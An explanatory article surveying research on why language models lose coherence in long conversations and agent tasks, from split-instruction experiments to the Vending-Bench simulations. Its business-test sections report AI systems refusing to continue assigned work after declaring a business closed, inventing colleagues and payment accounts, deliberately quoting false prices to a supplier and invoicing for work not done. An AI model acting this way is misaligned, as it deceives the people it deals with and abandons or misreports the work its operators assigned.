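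### Repeating the earlier instructions

Laban and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using the four pass-or-fail tasks. In one, each user message repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, the conversation ran as usual until a final message told the model that its answers had been wrong and listed all the pieces again.

| Model | Complete | List | Split | Split, repeated in every message | Split, repeated at the end |
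|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

Repeating the instructions in every message recovered about 18% of GPT-4o's loss, and the final reminder recovered about half. The final reminder is less practical, since a real user doesn't know which message will be the last. It gave GPT-4o the same requirements in one place as the list did, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the list. The main difference was the conversation before the reminder, including the model's own wrong answers.

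This supports the decision of experienced users who abandoned long chats. The researchers recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation. Warning GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once raised its score by only about one point.

The simulated user limits how far these results apply to real conversations. Its messages were very short, and it never gave up or misunderstood a reply. But splitting the instructions into only two messages was enough to lower performance. In a test of 31 longer instructions, GPT-4o's score in a bad run fell from 81 with one message to 38 with two and 19 with eight.

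A similar decline appears in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But the follow-up questions may have been harder, a problem that Laban and colleagues avoided by using the same task in every format. Access to documents didn't remove the effect in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where every retrieval method did worse when the question arrived in pieces.

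### Newer models and changing requests

Users also correct themselves and move on to new tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville simulated this with newer models in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026). For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, mention being vegan, change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. The researchers worked backwards from existing benchmark questions, so that the user's last message always completed the original question and they could grade the answer as usual.

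The full test had six changes: two added details, two corrections and two changes of task. The table shows how GPT-5.5 did with each kind of change and with all six.

| Benchmark (number of problems) | Complete request | Two details added | Two corrections | Two changes of task | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (200) | 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries (100) | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
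| Document research (100) | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software repair (50) | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Adding details is the closest match to the experiment with split instructions. It lowered GPT-5.5's maths score by only 3 points, while GPT-4o had lost 26 on problems from the same benchmark. The problems and simulated users differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a large improvement on this kind of task. In document research, however, adding details lowered GPT-5.5's score by 19 points. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since a fall of 6 points in software repair, for example, represents only three problems.

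On maths and database tasks, the models struggled most when the user changed the task. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted in the maths conversations, it was right 98% of the time after two added details and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after two changes of task. On database queries, a correct restatement of the request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score after changes of task from 65% to 75%, still below the original 80%. Losing track of the request therefore explains much of the drop in scores, but not all of it.

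Three of the nine models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero on software repair after all six changes. These zeros are weak evidence of how well the models followed the conversation, because GPT-5.1, at least, often used up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn, mostly on searching the code. The researchers didn't test any Claude models.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even a small error rate can be a serious problem in a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of completing two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing n steps is p^n. To find the length that the model completes with probability s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

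n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success at 99% accuracy per step, n is −0.693/−0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For example, a half-point rise in accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%, extends the 50% length from 69 steps to 138.

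The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from a more detailed model of agents' errors that success in long runs depends mainly on how quickly agents detect errors and recover from them.

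It also assumes that every step is equally difficult. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the model completes 69 steps about 60% of the time instead of 50%, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. A single average can make long tasks look less feasible than they are.

Errors are also not always independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages of a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that after an agent made an unusual tool call, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, even in comparisons of the same model on the same task. But a difficult part of the task could cause both unusual calls, rather than the first causing the second.

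A system can also make individual steps more reliable. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model carry out MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing all 196 steps would be 14% (0.99^196). The system made its arithmetic more reliable by calculating results several times and comparing them. The paper presents its result as evidence against pessimism based on such calculations. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the model could still lose track of which round it was on, though this didn't happen in that paper's own experiments, where the model wrote down a counter.

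### Planted errors and self-conditioning

To find out whether one error causes another, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words, such as 88 for "alarm" and −31 for "coach". In each turn, the user gives it a word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total. After "alarm" and "coach", the total would be 57.

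All but the smallest of the main models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without an error, which equals about 95% accuracy per step by the formula. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when the researchers tested these skills separately. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worst when they had to look up the numbers as well.

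Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the next number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The fall could have come from the growing transcript or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves. They kept the transcript the same length, changed only the proportion of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

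Some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the transcript contained no errors, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. They call this *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context. They planted the errors at random, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the result.

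Larger models stayed accurate over more turns than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but became less accurate as the researchers planted errors in those answers. One explanation is that models learn in training to produce likely continuations of a text, and a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

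Qwen3 models in reasoning mode didn't show the effect in this test. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at a task rather than continue a pattern. Another possible reason they give is that the chat program removes the models' earlier reasoning from the transcript, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't prevent the effect.

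The researchers also measured how many additions each model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | No | 6 at most |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, 2,176 steps at 80% would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. That accuracy is very high, but the task is simple and repetitive, while real work involves choices about what to do next. The test didn't include GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither was a reasoning model, so they probably had the same difficulty when they had to answer at once.

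These results seem to conflict with those of Laban and colleagues, who found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models when instructions arrived in pieces. The tasks may explain the difference. Every word in the addition task has a known number, so a model can recalculate the total without using its earlier answers. With split instructions, a reasoning model can answer too early and then build on its own assumptions. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

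Self-conditioning is harder to identify in real work. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, though this is a subjective judgement. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* provides more direct evidence. It tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had up to ten tries to repair their own faulty programs. Seeing all their earlier tries didn't help the models recover, and it lowered results by 7.5 points on the hardest benchmark. When the models never fixed a program, they repeated the same wrong version ten times in about 49% of cases with the full history, compared with 38% when they saw only criticism of the latest version.

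This resembles the experience of a Cursor user who lost a Saturday to repairs that caused new errors. In the experiment, the first repair produced 53% of the total improvement, so a user whose first correction achieves nothing may do better to start again than to continue.

### How GPT-4 defended false answers

An early error can also lead to more errors within a single answer. In May 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 usually gave the wrong answer and then invented a reason for it. For example, it said that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. (It is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685.)

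The researchers then asked GPT-4 about each invented reason in a new session, for instance whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 identified 87% of its false claims as false, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of these fabrications.

| Question | Wrong answers out of 500 | False claims GPT-4 later rejected | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 374 | 346 | 37 |
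| Was there such a senator? | 435 | 323 | 0 |
| Do these flights connect? | 442 | 417 | 21 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the order in which GPT-4 wrote its answers. In about 96% of cases the first token was "Yes" or "No", before the model had done any of the work the question required. The model then wrote an explanation consistent with that first word. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the overall error rate from 83.4% to 3.9%, but 55 of the 58 remaining wrong answers contained a claim that GPT-4 could reject when asked separately.

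The 83.4% isn't a general error rate, because every number was prime, as in Chen and colleagues' first test of GPT-4, and the right answer to every question about senators or flights was no. The check on the false claims has a similar weakness, since a model inclined to say "no" would usually reject them correctly. But errors fell with step-by-step reasoning, which supports the explanation because that prompt changes when the model commits to an answer without giving it any new facts.

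The experiment also supports one of Min and colleagues' explanations for the errors late in chatbots' biographies. GPT-4's invented reasons show that an early mistake can lead the model to make false claims it would otherwise reject. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happened in the biographies.

### Step count and context length

In an agent's work, the number of steps and the length of the transcript usually grow together. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate them in a study of nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of its four tasks, the model had to carry out a series of operations: updating account balances, following a variable through successive assignments, or editing a short string of characters. In the fourth, an agent task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by using a tool to find each link. The tasks had 2 to 32 steps, except the hidden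 chain, which stopped at 16 because the budget ran out.

The p^n curve fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The fit was only approximate, since accuracy per step wasn't constant. It averaged 58% in the first third of the longer runs and 44% in the last third, which is consistent with self-conditioning but could also be an effect of length.

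The results for the hidden chain look less like p^n.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

GPT-4o-mini completed four steps 100% of the time but eight steps only 20% of the time. If its accuracy per step were constant, a 20% success rate at eight steps would imply about 45% at four, so its performance dropped suddenly somewhere between those lengths. All the percentages are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each figure, so the exact position of the drop is uncertain.

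Mittal compared the effects of step count and context length by giving models the three series of operations in three formats. In the normal format, the model received one operation per turn and could see the whole conversation. The shortened format had the same number of turns, but the model saw only the recent ones and a record of the current state. In the third format, the model received all the operations in one message.

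| Format | Slope for each doubling of steps | Change in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per turn, full history | −0.44 | −36% |
| One operation per turn, shortened history | −0.69 | −50% |
| All operations in one message | −0.40 | −33% |

The slopes are in log-odds. If a model succeeds 80% of the time, doubling the number of steps lowers its success rate to about 72% with the full history and about 67% with the shortened one. Putting everything in one message lowered scores at every length, but scores fell with length at about the same rate as in the normal format.

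Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that context length does not. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second, because shortening the history also removed the model's earlier work, which the model may have needed. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in their addition task, where models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns. That task needs only the latest total from earlier turns, so removing old turns removed errors without removing anything useful. Whether a shorter history helps probably depends on what it leaves out.

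The study's predictions for longer tasks are also unreliable. Mittal gives an average accuracy of 61% per step and predicts a 42% success rate for an eight-step task, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Averaging separate curves for easy and hard tasks could produce a figure that high, but the paper doesn't describe that calculation. The models were also small or old by 2026, and the tests with planted errors suggest that reasoning models might decline differently.

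Sinha and colleagues' experiment with planted errors is better evidence on the role of length, because it varied the number of errors while keeping the transcript the same length. Over 100 short turns, errors affected the largest models but length hardly did. Du and colleagues' experiments with filler suggest, however, that length alone can harm performance in longer inputs.

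## Tests in which models ran a small business

The experiments on step count used short, artificial tasks with one right answer at each step. Running a business takes far longer and leaves a model more choices. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could keep a simple plan going while running a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety.

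### How the simulation works

The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order goods by email, stock the vending machine's 12 slots, set prices and collect the cash. A second model, the sub-agent, does the physical jobs on the first model's instructions. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real companies, and a formula sets each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Each use of a tool moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the model can also skip to the next morning.

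Before each action, the program sends the model only the last 30,000 tokens of history. To make up for this, the model can keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, because the program resends the recent history before every action.

The score is the model's net worth at the end, which is its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

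| Player | Runs | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 5 | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 |
| Human | 1 | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 |

GPT-4o lost money on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more than twice as much as the human. But Claude's mean net worth of $2,218 wasn't typical of its runs. Its net worth rose in three of the five runs, and those three must have averaged about $3,375 to produce that mean. With so few runs, its long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

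The human comparison is weaker still. It rests on one person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand. They played for five hours and reached day 67, while Claude's runs averaged roughly 120 simulated days. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they tried, which is plausible, but a single run can't show how much human results vary.

In its best run, Claude kept track of stock and average sales, and worked out that the machine sold more at weekends, which the human never discovered. But when the machine ran low, it ordered new goods even though it already had stock in storage. Across its runs, Claude wrote long daily summaries in the scratchpad and never looked at them again.

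### The run that ended with the FBI

Claude sold nothing in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. It had ordered stock, but it treated the goods as delivered before they arrived and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. The sub-agent reported errors because there was nothing to put in. Claude would have solved the problem by checking the inventory again later.

Claude took the errors as a system failure instead. It also acted as if the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, and at message 193 it wrote to an "Executive Team" about an imminent collapse. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

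None of Claude's tools could close the business, so the announcement had no effect and the daily fee continued. A new charge was good evidence that the business was still open, but Claude had already written that it was closed. At message 311 it complained of unauthorized fees after an official termination. At message 359 it addressed a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, alleging an "automated cyber financial crime".

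Here, fabrication led to loss of coherence. Claude falsely claimed to have closed the business, treated the closure as settled, and so abandoned the job it had been given. This led to more fabrications. When the program reminded Claude to continue, Claude refused, saying that "the business is dead" and that the FBI now had all the business's assets. It then wrote an entry for a federal crime database and a notice that the laws of physics ruled out the business's existence. At message 1,076, the last of the run, it answered the reminder with an empty reply.

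Claude's arithmetic was correct, but it misinterpreted the figures. The crime database entry listed $24 in stolen funds and $476 remaining, exactly what 12 daily fees would leave from $500. The breakdown resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors lead to more errors, but one transcript can't show what Claude would have done if someone had removed the closure notice.

Other runs went wrong at the same point. The order confirmation gives an expected delivery date, but the goods can arrive later that day, after the model has tried to stock the machine. In its worst run, o3-mini tried to stock the machine too early, looked for someone who could fix the problem, and then spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its "last few dollars" when it still had about half its starting money. Claude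 3.5 Haiku accused a wholesaler of keeping its payment and demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived, and began selling again.

Many runs failed over the same ambiguity about deliveries, so they are better evidence of how badly these models handled one kind of surprise than of how often they would lose coherence in another job. A clearer delivery email might have prevented many of the failures, but it wouldn't have changed how the models behaved after making a mistake.

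### Whether a full history caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models broke down when their history reached the 30,000-token limit. For each model, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the history filled.

| Model | Day sales stopped | Day history filled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
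| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days after its history had stopped growing, so a growing input does not fully explain why the models failed. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the history stopped growing and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

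The correlation between the two dates is low almost entirely because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but took 111 days to fill its history. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. The low correlation is therefore poor evidence against a connection, but this doesn't prove that a full history causes failure. The figures are averages, and something else, such as how active a model is, could affect both dates.

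The timing also does not rule out the length of the history as a cause. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their history had filled, five of them within 15 days. By then the program had started to drop old messages, so some models may have lost information they needed. A long history could also make every decision slightly riskier, and the resulting failure might come only weeks later.

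The researchers also ran GPT-4o mini five times at each of three history limits (10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens). The versions with more history did worse, which counts against dropped messages being the main problem and fits the experiments in which longer inputs made models less accurate. However, GPT-4o mini is a small model, and only two of its five runs at the standard setting made a profit, so luck could have changed the ranking. The amount of history made no significant difference to how much the model used its notes.

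A full history clearly wasn't the only cause of the breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its history filled, and GPT-4o mini's performance declined even with the 10,000-token limit. Claude's history normally took 51 days to fill, but the run involving the FBI broke down within 18, so the delivery email was probably still in the history. But the paper's abstract goes too far in suggesting that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", because the results don't rule out that long inputs and lost messages made them more likely.

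### A real shop with an invented colleague

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes a test of how a model handles real customers, which a simulation can't show. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service, while staff from Andon Labs did the physical work. It had tools for keeping notes because the full history would not have fit in its context window.

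The shop lost money, partly through poor judgement, such as selling metal cubes for less than they had cost. The two failures that chat users complained of, fabrication and loss of coherence, also contributed. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would abolish discount codes, then offered them again within days.

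On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although its instructions had called it "a digital agent".

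Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting at which security said that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. That meeting never took place either, but after giving this explanation Claudius went back to running the shop normally.

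Claudius's imaginary meeting gave it a reason to drop the claim that it was human, so an invention also ended the episode. In the simulated run, Claude's false closure notice had left it with no reason to continue. The episode supports few conclusions about recovery, because Anthropic doesn't know what set it off or how Claudius got out of it. Part of the setup was also misleading, since Claudius had been told that it was using email when it was using Slack, and employees deliberately tried to make it misbehave. The project shows that such failures can happen outside a simulation, but it doesn't show how often they do.

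The shop did better in a second phase. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and new roles were introduced together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model.

### Newer models and Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has replaced the original simulation with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. It gives the model the same $500 and $2 fee but lasts a simulated year, or between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers demand refunds. The model also has better tools for notes and reminders. The history limit is 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, so the program still drops old messages.

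The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, so results from the second version can't be compared directly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $2,218. The leaderboard doesn't give each model's worst run, but it gives the mean over five runs and a plus-or-minus figure, which together limit how low the worst run could have been. If the figure is the standard error of the mean, the worst run is at most four times the figure below the mean, and it reaches that limit only if the other four runs have the same score. If the figure is the standard deviation, the limit is tighter. The last column below applies the looser limit to scores from September 2026.

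| Model | Mean | Plus or minus | Lowest possible result of any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $11,219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $2,806 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $6,213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $4,267 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 | $2,140 |

By this calculation, every run by the ten leading models ended with at least about $2,100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to make a profit in two of its five runs, in a simulation whose suppliers were more honest. Better tools and a clearer goal account for some of the improvement, and would presumably have helped older models too.

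The models' coherence shows more directly in how steadily they worked than in their profits. In the original test, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the best models on the new version use their tools at a consistent rate all year.

Top scores have risen, but newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), dated 24 September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422. By 15 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 was 12th with $9,628, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report.

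### What a profit can hide

Fable 5.2's low score was partly due to caution, which is a separate problem from losing track of the business. The model recognized the simulation and recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. According to 新智元, it suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also bargained poorly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs said that caution explained only part of the low score, so the score doesn't measure how much the memory problems contributed.

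A model's honesty can also affect its score. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the resulting figures were what its previous distributor had charged. This differs from Claudius's invented payment account because the model worked out the false figures on purpose. Andon Labs observes that models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up deliberately.

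A model that refuses to deceive may earn less while being no less coherent. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception it had seen in other recent Claude models, but Opus 4.8 made much less money than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. According to a post collected on Backlist, a weakness described in Opus 4.8's system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, helps explain the decline. The model dealt poorly with adversarial agents, which in this simulation are suppliers who try to cheat.

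A model that breaks down early can also score higher than one that does mediocre trading for months, because it keeps most of its money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run and scored $476. GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run but averaged only $335.

The same thing happened with real money in December 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89, while Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. Few new businesses would make a profit in 77 hours whoever ran them, so these losses are weak evidence about coherence.

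Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour test in which each model had $300 and a computer. None earned anything. Almost all the models spent most of the time in a sleep mode they had chosen to enter, one for more than 40 hours without a break. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done.

The best models also still earn far less than Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's score. The estimate is a calculation of what the simulation allows, and human players would need to complete several runs to show how close people actually come.

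## What longer windows and newer models changed in long work

Profits were higher in Andon Labs' second vending simulation, but the models, the tools and the history limit all changed together, so the results don't show which change helped most. Commercial products changed in the same ways between 2023 and 2026. Context windows grew from 8,192 tokens to about a million, models became better at using text anywhere in the window, and the programs around them became better at choosing what to keep in it. A few experiments change only one of these factors.

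### One million tokens

A million tokens is about 750,000 words of English, or 122 times the original GPT-4's window. The conversation about the school renovation plan, which overflowed GPT-4's window at the fourth exchange, would fit in a million-token window until the 2,483rd, a length few ordinary chats reach.

A full window is still expensive. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, a third of GPT-4's launch price. But a question with a million tokens of context costs $10 at that rate, whereas filling GPT-4's window cost 24 cents. An agent that sent a million tokens before each of 100 steps would cost $1,000, less any discount for text the server had already stored. Companies therefore have a reason to keep the history short even when the model could read all of it.

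### Telling eight similar passages apart

Early needle tests hid one out-of-place sentence in a collection of essays. MRCR v2, a benchmark from OpenAI, hides several nearly identical passages in a long conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times, and the model must reproduce the third poem. Searching for matching words would find all eight poems, so the model also has to keep track of their order. The score depends on how closely the reply matches the correct text.

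| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

On the longest inputs, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 26.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, to 3.7 for its successor. Both models read inputs of the same length, so a larger window can't explain the improvement. Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs.

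That may be right for finding a passage the user can describe. But MRCR prompts describe the target in the same words as the original request. NoLiMa removed this shared wording, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse. MRCR also doesn't test whether a model applies information it could find. A model with a perfect score could return the third of eight draft budgets on request and still recommend a heating system that exceeds the user's spending limit, because nobody had asked it about the limit.

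GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, comes closer to testing the use of a whole text. The prompt lists many links between points with meaningless names, and the model has to follow them. For example, it might be asked for every point two links away from A. If A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E, the answer is D and E. The lines about B and C may be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart, and the model has to find the line about A before it can identify them as relevant. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra include no GraphWalks score, and they give no MRCR scores for Claude models.

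OpenAI also admits that its earlier models "sometimes treated steering messages as a new goal" and lost track of the original request. Tack and colleagues measured a similar problem when their simulated users changed the task. OpenAI says Astra takes in new requirements without dropping the broader task, but it gives no figures.

### What a summary loses

OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that each compaction, or summary of older text, can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. These losses accumulate because each summary can draw only on the one before it. If each summary kept 90% of the details that later work needed, 59% would be left after five summaries.

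With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another method in Codex, its coding agent. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. For example, a summary of a morning's debugging might record only that the login test now passes, leaving out that the first attempted fix broke password resets. The notes might include that failure. If they didn't, the model could still search for the output of the failed test and avoid trying the same fix again.

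Searching helps only if the model suspects there is something to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never reread its own notes in the vending simulation. The Codex feature was experimental and off by default at launch, though OpenAI planned to turn it on by default for Astra within weeks. The announcement doesn't compare Astra's work with and without it.

Willison gives such a comparison for another change in how a program handles Astra's history. It uses ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. Astra scored 62.7% with the test's default program, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000, with a program that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations. The model was the same, so the 37-point gain came from how the program handled its history. It is unclear how much of the gain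 came from compaction, because the program also preserved the reasoning.

### Searches that stop too early

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents looking for hard-to-find answers are affected when a long search fills the window with dead ends. They gave four open models, with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, up to 100 turns of searching and reading pages, and ran each question five times. A language model classified each run as ending in a confident answer, an uncertain answer, giving up, or hitting a limit with no answer. Its labels matched those of human experts on 98.7% of a sample of 300.

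The agents usually stopped long before they reached their limits on context or turns. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, Qwen3.5 answered 35.0% of questions correctly. In 53.4% of runs it gave up or gave a wrong answer with low confidence. None of its runs hit either limit, so a larger window would only have added context that the agents weren't using.

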